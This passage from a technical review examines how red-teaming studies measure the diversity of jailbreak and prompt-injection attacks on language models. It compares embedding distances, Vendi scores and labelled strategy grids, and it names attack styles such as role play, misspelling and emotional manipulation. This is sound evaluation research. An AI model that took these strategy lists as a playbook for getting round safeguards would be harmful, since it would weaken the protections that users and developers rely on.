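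The projection may explain this. The embedding of a near-copy is φ(*x*) + δ, where *x* is the original example and δ is a small difference. If *x* belongs to the batch that defines the subspace, subtracting the projection onto that subspace removes φ(*x*) completely and leaves only part of δ. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it treats these tiny remainders like full-sized embeddings. Two copies with small, unrelated differences in wording can then appear to have entirely different styles.

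The method also assumes that attackers pursue their assigned goals. In the test on unsafe content, the attackers that wrote sequences met the criterion for their assigned goal only 3 percent of the time and mostly satisfied a general moderation classifier instead. The subtraction removed directions associated with the assigned goals, so differences between the subjects the attackers actually chose may have remained and been counted as style.

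A more direct test varies goal and strategy separately, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *CoFiBreak*. They combined each of 50 harmful goals with five strategies from one published list (Déjà Vu) and nine from another (PAP). A language model wrote an attack for each combination. The researchers computed the average cosine similarity of pairs of attacks that shared the goal, the strategy or both.

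| Strategy list and embedding model | Same goal, same strategy | Same goal, different strategy | Different goal, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu, text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP, text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowered embedding similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Strategy therefore affects the embeddings, but the goal affects them two to five times as much.

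Mean pairwise distance would rank the first set of attacks imagined earlier, a hundred role-play attacks with different goals, as more diverse than the second, ten different strategies for one goal. In the data from Song and colleagues, pairs that share a strategy but not a goal have an average cosine distance of 0.60 to 0.65, while pairs that share a goal but not a strategy average 0.35 to 0.45. The ranking is the same with either embedding model and either list. The experiment is limited because one language model wrote all the attacks and may have carried out some strategies only superficially. But the gap is large, and the score would mislead anyone who uses it to judge how many kinds of defence a test has covered.

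Song and colleagues also remove the goal before measuring diversity, but they use LEACE, which adjusts the embeddings until no linear classifier can tell which goal a text pursues. They fit it to attacks labelled by goal, which avoids treating the wording of an example as part of the goal. The adjustment changes the ranking of attackers considerably. On AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the diversity score of an attacker called ADV-LLM fell from 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all of its apparent variety came from the list of goals. Another attacker, Jailbreak-R1, fell from second place to eighth out of ten.

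These rankings need some caution because the attacker that Song and colleagues built moved from joint fifth to first, and its training had rewarded distance after a similar adjustment. They also warn that nonlinear or more detailed information about the goal may survive erasure. Their controlled comparison used ordinary embeddings, so it does not establish that the distance left after erasure tracks strategy any better than it tracks wording. They use labels to compare strategies because the embedding score "does not reveal the strategy differences".

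Comparing only attacks with the same goal avoids the largest of these confounds but not the others. *X-Teaming* (2025) describes ten attack plans for one harmful request as strategically diverse, and cites an average embedding distance of 0.82. Each plan specifies a persona and a context as well as an approach. Changing the persona from a technology journalist to a drama teacher changes much of a plan's vocabulary, but may not change how the attack works.

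### Human judgements of form and content

Mean pairwise distance became common before anyone had tested it systematically against human judgement. Tevet and Berant (2020) proposed such a test in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They create sets of texts whose diversity they control, then check whether a measure ranks the sets correctly. Their tests separate form (how a text says something) from content (what it says).

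For the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to the same prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then picked one response and rewrote it five times, changing the words but keeping the content. A good measure of content diversity should score the sets with different content higher. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set (different or same content), where 0 means no relation and higher values mean better separation.

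| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings of the whole set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embedding distance did much better than counting words, and for replies it came close to the human ratings, which is good evidence that embeddings capture something beyond phrasing. But wording still contributed. Tevet and Berant assembled a harder collection in which the share of distinct n-grams did not correlate with content diversity, and every automatic measure based on a neural network did substantially worse on it.

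In another test, they varied the sampling temperature of a language model and found that the n-gram measures followed the temperature more closely than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the text. Sentence-BERT distance also followed temperature, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.80. An attacking model that samples more randomly can therefore increase its embedding diversity without producing much new content.

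Distinguishing form from content doesn't settle whether attacks use different strategies, because a strategy can change either one. Role play adds a character and a scene, which are content. Deliberate misspelling is a recognised tactic that changes only form. An attack's goal and the subject matter of a fictional setting are also content. A measure could pass Tevet and Berant's test and still mostly reflect goals and settings, which is roughly what Song and colleagues found.

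It would help to have people judge attacks directly, but there seems to be no human study of attack diversity with comparable controls. The remark by Beutel and colleagues about uniform attacks is an impression from reading examples. Tevet and Berant's work suggests how to run a human study. In their temperature test, ratings of a whole set were more accurate than averages of pairwise similarity ratings and cost a third as much. However, raters had trouble with sets of more than ten texts and tended to rate a set as less diverse when its texts were of poor quality. A study of thousands of attacks would therefore have to sample small sets and keep raters from mistaking clumsy attacks for repetitive ones.

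### Different methods for the same problem

The closest controlled test of strategy comes from mathematics, where people can solve the same problem correctly by different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it from a different perspective, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two labels for each pair. Even with a written definition, they sometimes disagreed. The two labels matched for 80 percent of the pairs overall, but for only 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability.

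Lee and colleagues identify two reasons why distances depart from these labels. First, correct solutions share a lot of material whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and standard setup. This shared material made up 61.2 percent of the text in the median problem by their measure, and where it was high, both cosine distance and word overlap became much worse at detecting a change of approach. Second, slightly paraphrasing the wording or notation was enough to push two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches.

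To test more solutions, they had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. The model agreed with the human labels for 85 percent of the pairs, and for 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed. The researchers then compared sets of four solutions to the same problem, where one set contained one more approach than the other. Their concordance score is the share of comparisons in which a diversity measure gives the higher value to the set with more approaches, so guessing would score 50 percent.

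Tier 1 compares one approach with two, Tier 2 compares two with three, and Tier 3 compares three with four. Mean cosine distance performed reasonably well in Tier 1 but substantially worse in Tiers 2 and 3, as did the other measures. Lee and colleagues found the same decline when they repeated the test with two other general embedding models and two designed for code. The decline also appeared with Olympiad problems, so it is not specific to one embedding model or one set of problems.

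Some of the decline comes from averaging. A set of four solutions has six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs involve different approaches.

| Tier | Pairs with different approaches, less varied set | Pairs with different approaches, more varied set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

A new approach changes four pairs in Tier 1 but only one in the higher tiers, so ordinary variation in wording can hide it more easily there. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because cosine distance was also the weakest of three measures when Lee and colleagues compared individual pairs. They measured how often a pair with different approaches lay farther apart than a pair with the same approach. A simple count of shared two-word sequences did best for two of the three models that wrote the solutions.

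The study also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without rewards for diversity. Before training, the model used an average of 2.30 distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the average fell to 1.71. A method that also rewarded differences between embeddings ended at 1.69, and the difference from 1.71 is well within the variation between runs. Another method rewarded low word overlap and ended at 1.61. Its textual diversity rose later in training, but 80.6 percent of that rise came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

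These findings carry over to attacks only partly. The training result describes a danger that also arises when a red-teaming system rewards distance, and attacks on the same goal share material because each has to convey that goal. Attack strategies may be easier to detect than methods of proof, however, because a fictional scene or an appeal to authority usually shows in the vocabulary, whereas two methods of proof can use nearly the same symbols. But the mathematical comparisons always hold the problem fixed, while most collections of attacks mix many goals, which adds the confound that Song and colleagues found to be the largest. The mathematics study makes it doubtful that a small increase in mean distance reflects an additional strategy, but its concordance rates cannot serve as estimates for attacks.

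### Rewarding and counting labelled strategies

If distances do not follow strategy, a tester can label strategies and count them. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that variety among embeddings need not produce variety in attack style or in the type of harm. They set up a grid of 14 risk categories, such as privacy violations and non-violent crime, and 11 attack styles, such as role play, hypotheticals and emotional manipulation. This gives 154 combinations. Four attacking models train in parallel on different styles, and each receives a combination to aim for. The reward for an attack *x* with reply *y* is the average, over replies, of

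The formula multiplies together the probability that the reply falls in the requested risk category, the probability that the attack has the requested style, and the probability that the reply is unsafe.

A safety classifier estimates the first and third factors, and an LLM judge estimates the second. The factors are multiplied, so a successful attack in the wrong style scores low.

Wang and colleagues keep the most successful attack for each combination and report two scores. Coverage is the share of combinations with at least one attack, and the QD-Score is the sum of these attacks' unsafe-reply probabilities. They compare their system with an attacker rewarded only for unsafe replies and with GFlowNets. The GFlowNets method samples attacks in proportion to their reward and uses embedding distance, among other checks, to keep near-copies out of its training data.

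| Attacker | Coverage, Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage, Gemma 2 9B | Coverage, Qwen2.5 7B | QD-Score, Llama 3.1 8B | QD-Score, Gemma 2 9B | QD-Score, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies only | 58% | 58% | 68% | 64.2 | 63.9 | 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% | 80.2 | 77.0 | 101.3 |
| Labelled categories | 96% | 98% | 98% | 102.2 | 93.9 | 130.2 |

GFlowNets, the attacker that relied on distances, left between a fifth and a quarter of the grid's combinations empty. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled combinations gives an average unsafe-reply probability on Llama 3.1 of about 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.69 for labelled categories. The two methods are also fairly close on the other targets. The higher QD-Scores for labelled categories therefore came mostly from filling more combinations rather than from stronger attacks within each one. Coverage alone can mislead,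 because failed attacks also fill combinations.

As with embedding rewards, the attacker's training objective and its evaluation are nearly the same, so the attacker could score well just by learning the quirks of one judge model. Wang and colleagues tested for this by having a different language model relabel the attack styles. The QD-Score of their system fell by 2 to 10 percent and that of GFlowNets by 4 to 11 percent. Their system kept its lead, which makes it unlikely that the attacker had merely learned one judge's quirks.

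The mathematics study shows that a labelled reward can fail in the same way as a distance reward. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a reward from an LLM judge that grouped solutions by approach. By that judge's count, the trained models used 1.66 to 1.79 approaches in 16 solutions, about the same as a model trained only for correctness. By the count of a judge not used in training, they used 1.43 to 1.50, while the model trained only for correctness used 1.79.

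Coverage also ignores how attacks spread over the categories. *ASPIRE*, a system for finding prompt-injection weaknesses in AI agents, uses two scores that take this into account. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, sort each confirmed weakness by its consequence, the method of injection and the environment in which the injection occurs. Suppose there are *K* categories and *N* items, of which *n_k* fall in category *k*, and let *p_k* = *n_k*/*N*. The normalised entropy is

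*H* = −Σ *p_k* ln *p_k* / ln *K*,

which is 1 when the items are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall in one category. The Gini–Simpson index, corrected for small samples, is

*D* = 1 − Σ *n_k*(*n_k* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

the probability that two different items drawn at random belong to different categories. It equals the mean pairwise distance if two items have distance 0 when they share a category and 1 when they do not. The averaging is the same as in an embedding score, but a labeller supplies the distances.

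Take three sets of 20 attacks, sorted into four strategies.

| Attacks per strategy | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The two scores differ on the second and third sets because entropy rises more when attacks reach rare categories, while the Gini–Simpson index depends more on whether a few categories dominate. He and colleagues report both for this reason. In their experiments, four attacking models had similar entropy for injection methods, between 0.77 and 0.79. Their entropy for consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, because the weakest model on this measure kept producing the same few kinds of harm. Separate scores show a tester which aspect of the attacks is narrow, which a single average distance between whole texts cannot do.

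Category scores depend heavily on the list of categories, though. In the third set above, deleting the two unused strategies from the list would raise the normalised entropy from 0.50 to 1.00 without changing any attack. In the first set, merging the strategies into two pairs would leave the entropy at 1.00 but lower the Gini–Simpson index from 0.79 to 0.53. Neither score can reflect an unlisted strategy, since the labeller must either leave out the attacks that use it or assign them to the nearest category. Embedding distance needs no list and could at least flag an attack unlike the rest.

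The lists also differ in what they count as a strategy. Five of the 11 styles that Wang and colleagues use are slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play and uncommon dialects, which all concern wording. Song and colleagues train their attacker with seven broad strategies but evaluate it with a dictionary of 397. Their labelling itself relies on embeddings, because an embedding model selects the 20 dictionary entries closest to each message in an attack, and a language model then chooses among them. If the embedding model ranks the right strategy below twentieth, the language model cannot choose it. Wang and colleagues propose using human feedback to test style judges in future work.

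*Auto-RT* (2025) measures the semantic similarity between the strategies an attacker generates, but it also adds a test that depends on neither distances nor labels. The testers defend the target against the strategies from a first round, let the attacker try again, and record how often it still succeeds. Continued success suggests that the attacker has methods the defence did not cover. But the result depends on the quality of the defence. If the target has only learned to refuse particular phrases, an old strategy in new words will succeed again and look like a new one.

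## Which way of summarising the distances tracks diversity best?

An embedding-based diversity score reduces many distances to one number, and most red-teaming papers do this by taking the mean. Su and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such formulas and found that, on real text, the mean did poorly and a measure called Graph Entropy did best. But they compared sets of encyclopedia sentences, and Graph Entropy has a flaw that matters more for attacks.

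### Variety, balance and disparity

This is difficult partly because "diverse" covers several properties. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) found the same three properties in fields from ecology to energy policy. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

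If a set of attacks uses only role play and hypothetical framing, adding some in an uncommon language increases its variety. If 98 of 100 attacks are role play, the set's balance is low even if the other two come from different families. Role play, hypothetical framing and story-writing all wrap a request in fiction, so a set built from those three has less disparity than one built from role play, misspelling and translation.

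Stirling points out that variety and balance already depend on disparity, because someone has to decide when two things differ enough to count as separate categories. Twenty beetle species are less diverse than a smaller number of insect, reptile and mammal species. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, adds that the classification sets an upper limit on variety. The entropy and Gini–Simpson scores that He and colleagues compute for prompt injections measure variety and balance, but they treat every pair of categories as equally different.

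Stirling doubts that any single index can combine the three properties in a uniquely correct way, since their relative importance depends on the purpose. He proposes a formula with adjustable weights, whose basic form is

*D* = Σ *d_ij* *p_i* *p_j*, summed over all pairs of categories,

where *d_ij* is the distance between two categories and *p_i* and *p_j* are their shares of the set. In a large set where all attacks of one family have the same embedding, mean pairwise distance is twice this sum. The mean therefore does respond to all three properties, but it responds weakly to variety once there are more than a few families. With *K* equally common families, all at distance *d* from one another, it equals

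*d*(1 − 1/*K*).

Going from two families to ten raises the mean distance from 0.50*d* to 0.90*d*, but going from ten to fifty raises it only to 0.98*d*. A slight change in wording across the whole set could also raise it by 0.08*d*.

### Five formulas and a worked example

For a set of *n* texts, let *s_ij* be the cosine similarity of texts *i* and *j*, and let *d_ij* = 1 − *s_ij* be their cosine distance.

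- Mean pairwise distance is Σ *d_ij* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), summed over all pairs.
- Chamfer distance is (1/*n*) Σ min *d_ij*, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour.
- Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion links all the texts into one network, using the *n* − 1 links with the smallest possible total length, and reports that length.
- The Vendi score is exp(−Σ *λ_i* ln *λ_i*), where the *λ_i* are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities after dividing every entry by *n*.
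- Graph Entropy divides each text's distances by their sum, *f_ij* = *d_ij* / Σ *d_ik*, and adds up −*f_ij* ln *f_ij* over all texts and all their neighbours. It is high when each text is about equally far from all the others.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species' shares gives an effective number of species. The Vendi score replaces those shares with the eigenvalues of the texts' similarity matrix, divided by the number of texts, *n*. These values add up to 1 and show how the set divides among perpendicular directions. If the set consists of groups of identical texts and the groups' embeddings are perpendicular to one another, the nonzero values are the groups' shares of the set. The score runs from 1, when all texts are identical, to *n*, when all their embeddings are perpendicular.

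Suppose set A has two distinct attacks, each written twice, and the two attacks have a cosine similarity of 0. Set B has four attacks with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair. In set A, four of the six pairs have distance 1 and two have distance 0, so the mean distance is 4/6 = 0.667. In set B, all six pairs have distance 2/3, so the mean is also 0.667.

The eigenvalues of set A are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, which give a Vendi score of exp(ln 2) = 2. In set B, the similarity that all four attacks share produces one large eigenvalue, (1 + 3 × 1/3)/4 = 1/2. The other three are (1 − 1/3)/4 = 1/6 each. The score is

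exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6) = √12 ≈ 3.46.

The table adds a set C, which consists of four near-copies of one attack with a similarity of 0.99 between every pair.

| Measure | A: two attacks, each twice | B: four attacks | C: four near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.010 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.667 | 0.010 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 3.46 | 1.05 |
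| Graph Entropy | 2.77 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Every measure except the mean separates A from B, but Chamfer distance ranks the near-copies in C above the two distinct attacks in A, because the exact duplicates in A reduce its score to zero. Graph Entropy gives C the same score as B because it divides out the overall size of the distances. Four barely different attacks therefore score as high as four very different ones if they are equally evenly spaced.

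The Vendi score described above has order 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends it to other orders, written *q*. Higher orders depend more on the largest groups. Of the earlier sets of 20 attacks, one was split 14, 2, 2 and 2 among four strategies and the other 10 and 10 between two. If attacks had identical embeddings within each strategy and perpendicular embeddings across strategies, order 1 would give 2.56 for the first set and 2.00 for the second. Order 2 would give 1.92 and 2.00, which reverses the ranking.

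### Where the formulas go wrong

The mean distance can miss duplicates like those in set A, and duplicates can even raise it. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) places 16 points in a unit square. Their mean distance is 0.71 when they form an even grid and 0.91, the highest possible value, when four identical points sit at each corner. An attacker trained to maximise mean distance could in principle do best by repeating a few attacks that are far apart.

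Friedman and Dieng found the same problem in samples from models that generate molecules. One model produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked it among the most diverse models, while the Vendi score ranked it last.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three conditions for a reliable measure. The score should rise when any distance increases, rise when a duplicate is replaced with something new, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two measures that do, but both are impractical to compute except on small sets. Graph Entropy and spanning-tree dispersion were not among the 14, but Graph Entropy fails the first condition because doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

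A measure that fails a condition can still be useful in practice. The counterexample for the Vendi score has three points on a circle, and moving one of them away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the points have a clearly negative cosine similarity, which is uncommon between text embeddings. The counterexamples with duplicates are more worrying for red-teaming, because attacking models often repeat themselves.

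### EmbDivBench

Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench to see how the measures behave on data. Each test is a series of five datasets of 10,000 items, and only one of Stirling's components changes from one dataset to the next. The items belong to categories, which belong to broader groups, and the number of groups stands in for disparity.

| Component | What changes over the five datasets | What stays fixed |
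|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories | 10 groups, equal category sizes |
| Balance | From equal sizes to one category with half the items and four more with 30 percent | 50 categories, 10 groups |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 groups | 50 categories, equal sizes |

The simulated tier consists of random clusters of 384-dimensional vectors, with no text. The natural tier uses sentences from Wikipedia. Its categories are topics, and its groups are domains such as engineering. The sentence embeddings come from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model that Zhao and colleagues used to reward and score attacks. In a manual check of 750 sentences, 17.9 percent did not fit their topic label, though the rate was similar across the five levels.

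Su and colleagues ran 21 measures on every series, repeated each series with five random seeds, and computed the rank correlation between the scores and the true order. Each series has only five datasets, so swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and the test cannot detect small differences between measures.

On the simulated data, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and Graph Entropy, reached correlations of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between seeds. On Wikipedia sentences, no measure reached that standard, and the average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its simulated value. Graph Entropy had the highest average, 0.88. The best measures of other types were cluster inertia (the spread of items around the centres of automatically found clusters) at 0.85, Chamfer distance at 0.82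 and the Vendi score at 0.77. Unlike the simulated vectors, real embeddings crowd around common directions, which may explain some of the general decline.

The design of the variety test helps explain why the mean did so badly. The test always uses ten domains, so 90 percent of pairs come from different domains at every level. Raising the number of topics from 10 to 50 changes only about 8 percent of pairs, from same-topic to related-topic. Chance differences in the distances between the chosen topics can hide that change in an average over all pairs, while a nearest-neighbour measure is less affected by the distant pairs.

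No measure in either tier responded to only one component. Su and colleagues' criterion was a correlation of at least 0.9 with that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 with each of the other two. A tester therefore can't tell from a higher score whether the attacks cover more families, cover them more evenly or use families that are further apart.

Changing the embedding model altered some of the results. Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Disparity remained the hardest component to track and no measure performed perfectly, but the mean's performance depended on the model. It tracked both variety and balance poorly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3, while with E5 it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3.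 The measures can only detect differences that the embeddings capture, and with a fourth model, trained to represent writing style, they could not detect the differences in topic at all.

Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or spanning-tree dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and spanning-tree dispersion for disparity, though they describe this last choice as the best available rather than reliable. When no component has priority, they suggest Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score, which takes far less computation on large sets. The case against the mean is strongest for small models like MiniLM, which red-teaming researchers have often used, and weaker for Qwen3, where the mean did reasonably well on two of the components.

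### Graph Entropy with few groups

Graph Entropy's lead is harder to generalise to other data. The same research group later released a software package with 22 measures. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) tested the package's three default measures on 1,000 lines of text drawn from a growing number of sources.

| Sources | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Graph Entropy |
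|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.812 | 90.10 | 6,898.4 |
| News and research abstracts | 0.917 | 137.60 | 6,897.5 |
| The same plus GitHub | 0.941 | 178.77 | 6,900.9 |
| The same plus YouTube | 0.952 | 202.67 | 6,902.2 |

The maximum Graph Entropy for 1,000 texts is 1,000 × ln 999, or about 6,907, so news alone already reaches 99.9 percent of it. Adding the second source lowers the score slightly, although the other two measures rise considerably.

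The dip occurs because Graph Entropy is higher when distances are more even. Most texts from a single source are about equally far apart, but adding a second source creates a mixture of short and long distances. For a large set divided into equal groups, with the same distance within every group and a single longer distance between groups, Graph Entropy is highest with one group, drops with two, and then rises with each further group. EmbDivBench could not show this drop because its series start at ten categories.

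An attacker that repeats one strategy with evenly varied wording could therefore outscore an attacker that uses two strategies. Testers most need to tell attackers apart when the attackers use one strategy or only a few, and better performance with ten to fifty topics does little to help with that.

### From encyclopedia topics to attacks

EmbDivBench also groups sentences by topic rather than by attack strategy, so a measure does well if variation within a topic does not disturb its ranking. Attacks on one harmful goal all share a topic, so the differences between their strategies would count as variation within a category. The benchmark does not test whether a measure can detect that variation.

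The controlled comparison of goals and strategies showed that the goal affects similarity much more than the strategy does, which is a problem in a collection with many goals. The Vendi score and Chamfer distance use the same embeddings as the mean, so they may measure the diversity of goals more accurately without measuring the diversity of strategies any better. Computing a separate score for each goal removes this confound, but no one has tested whether any of the formulas then tracks the diversity of strategies.

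Attack sets also differ in structure from the benchmark's sets of Wikipedia sentences. Many contain a few hundred or a few thousand attacks, and some comparisons use sequences of only ten. A collapsed attacker may repeat the same attack word for word. Chamfer distance is very sensitive to such repeats, which are presumably rare among Wikipedia sentences. The benchmark's sentences are 100 to 300 characters long, while an attack can run to several paragraphs. A single attack can also combine role play with translation, which doesn't fit a scheme where every item has one category.

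For attacks on a single goal, the Vendi score is probably the safest of the five as a general summary. It gives low scores to both exact duplicates and near-copies, and its unit is easy to interpret. Chamfer distance is a useful supplement for finding near-copies after the tester has counted and removed exact duplicates. Neither measure shows that the attacks use different strategies.

### Equalising set size and the number of successes

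Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare only sets of equal size, as do Su and colleagues in EmbDivBench, but red-teaming routinely produces sets of unequal size. For example, Zhao and colleagues compute diversity only on the successful attacks, so the attacker with the higher success rate has the larger set. In the first PersonaTeaming experiment, success rates of 0.11 and 0.28 on 2,000 attempts each correspond to about 220 and 560 successful attacks.

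Most of the measures change with set size even when the attacker stays the same. For example, an attacker might choose uniformly at random among 50 fixed attacks whose embeddings are all perpendicular to one another. The table shows the average scores for samples of 20 and 200 attacks.

| Measure | 20 attacks | 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.68 | 0.02 |
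| Spanning-tree dispersion | 15.6 | 48.1 |
| Vendi score | about 16 | about 44 |
| Graph Entropy | 58 | 1,055 |

Chamfer distance falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a copy of any given attack. Spanning-tree dispersion and the Vendi score rise because more of the 50 attacks appear. Graph Entropy rises mainly because it sums one term per text. The mean has the advantage of staying the same on average, although it is less precise in a small sample.

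Dividing by the number of attacks does not solve the problem, because it would turn the Vendi scores of 16 and 44 into about 0.8 and 0.2, and the larger sample would then look less diverse. The Vendi scores of around 0.12 in *DiveR-CT* are below the measure's minimum of 1, so Zhao and colleagues must have rescaled them, perhaps in this way.

The Vendi score levels off once the sample is large enough. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) shows that with cosine similarity, the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of embedding dimensions. On a collection of photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost stopped rising at 5,000 items. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising at 20,000. Many sets of successful attacks contain far fewer than 5,000 items.

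The practical remedy is to average the scores of many random subsets of equal size, as Lee and colleagues do for Self-BLEU. This works for every measure in the table, though the subsets can be no larger than the smallest set of successes. Giving each attacker the same number of attempts is not enough, since the sets of successes can still differ several-fold in size.

However, scores from equal-sized samples don't show how many strategies each attacker has found. Suppose one attacker has 100 successes spread evenly over five strategies, and another has 1,000 successes, with 900 in one strategy and ten in each of ten others. If attacks using the same strategy had identical embeddings and different strategies had perpendicular ones, samples of 100 would give Vendi scores of about 5 for the first attacker and 1.7 for the second. The second attacker is much more repetitive, but a tester who wants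 to fix weaknesses also needs to know that it found eleven ways to make the target misbehave, compared with five for the first.

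## What does anisotropy do to cosine similarity, and does correcting it help?

Every formula in the previous section uses the distances between embeddings without correcting them. Some models produce anisotropic embeddings, which crowd around a common direction. Even unrelated texts then have a high cosine similarity, when it ought to be near 0. This can make a varied set of attacks look repetitive, or an unrelated training item look like a duplicate.

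*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in the word vectors of the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in most of GPT-2's layers and nearly 1 in the last. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word indicates a close match if random words average 0, but an unusually large difference if they average 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words from each score.

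Those models were trained to predict text, but embedding models, which are trained to measure similarity, can be anisotropic too. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 embedding models. If unit-length embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out and their average would have a length near 0. The actual lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. The square of this length is the average cosine similarity of random sentence pairs, which therefore ranged from about 0.04 to 0.74 across the models.

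### How a common component shrinks distances

Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a distinctive part of length 1 and a common component *m* that is the same for every text. Two texts then have the embeddings *r* + *m* and *s* + *m*. If *m* has length *c* and is perpendicular to both *r* and *s*, then

(*r* + *m*) · (*s* + *m*) = *r* · *s* + *c*²,

and each embedding has a squared length of 1 + *c*². Dividing gives

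cosine similarity = (*r* · *s* + *c*²) / (1 + *c*²),

cosine distance = (1 − *r* · *s*) / (1 + *c*²).

| Similarity of the distinctive parts | Distance, *c* = 0 | Distance, *c* = 1 | Distance, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With *c* = 3, two texts with perpendicular distinctive parts are only 0.1 apart. But every distance shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the pairs is unchanged and each text keeps the same nearest neighbours. If one attacker's mean pairwise distance was twice another's, it still is. Ratios between attackers also stay the same for Chamfer distance and spanning-tree dispersion, and Graph Entropy doesn't change.

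By contrast, adding a common component with *c* = 3 lowers the Vendi score of four perpendicular attacks from 4 to 1.42, and the score of a set of two such attacks, each written twice, from 2 to 1.22. The first set still scores higher in this example, but by only 16 percent instead of 100 percent.

Fixed thresholds work much worse. With *c* = 3, even texts whose distinctive parts point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept every pair. Scores from different embedding models are also no longer comparable. Ren and colleagues found that random Wikipedia sentences are on average 0.96 apart with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but only 0.28 apart with multilingual-e5-large-instruct. A set of attacks with a mean pairwise distance of 0.25 is therefore quite repetitive if measured with the first model, but almost as varied as random Wikipedia sentences if measured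 with the second.

Even with one embedding model, ratios are only safe if *c* is the same for both sets. Some models accept an instruction along with the text, and Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to classify the text raised the length of the average embedding from 0.849 to 0.926, which implies that the average distance between the same sentences fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Someone who embedded two sets of attacks with different instructions could therefore find a twofold difference in diversity caused entirely by the instructions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that use cosines to detect bias in word embeddings, where uneven distortion could exaggerate a real effect or hide it.

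This kind of anisotropy is a minor problem for much of the red-teaming research. Zhao and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose average embedding vector is the shortest of the 38 models. A component common to all text shrinks its distances by only about 4 percent.

### What a cosine of 0.8 means

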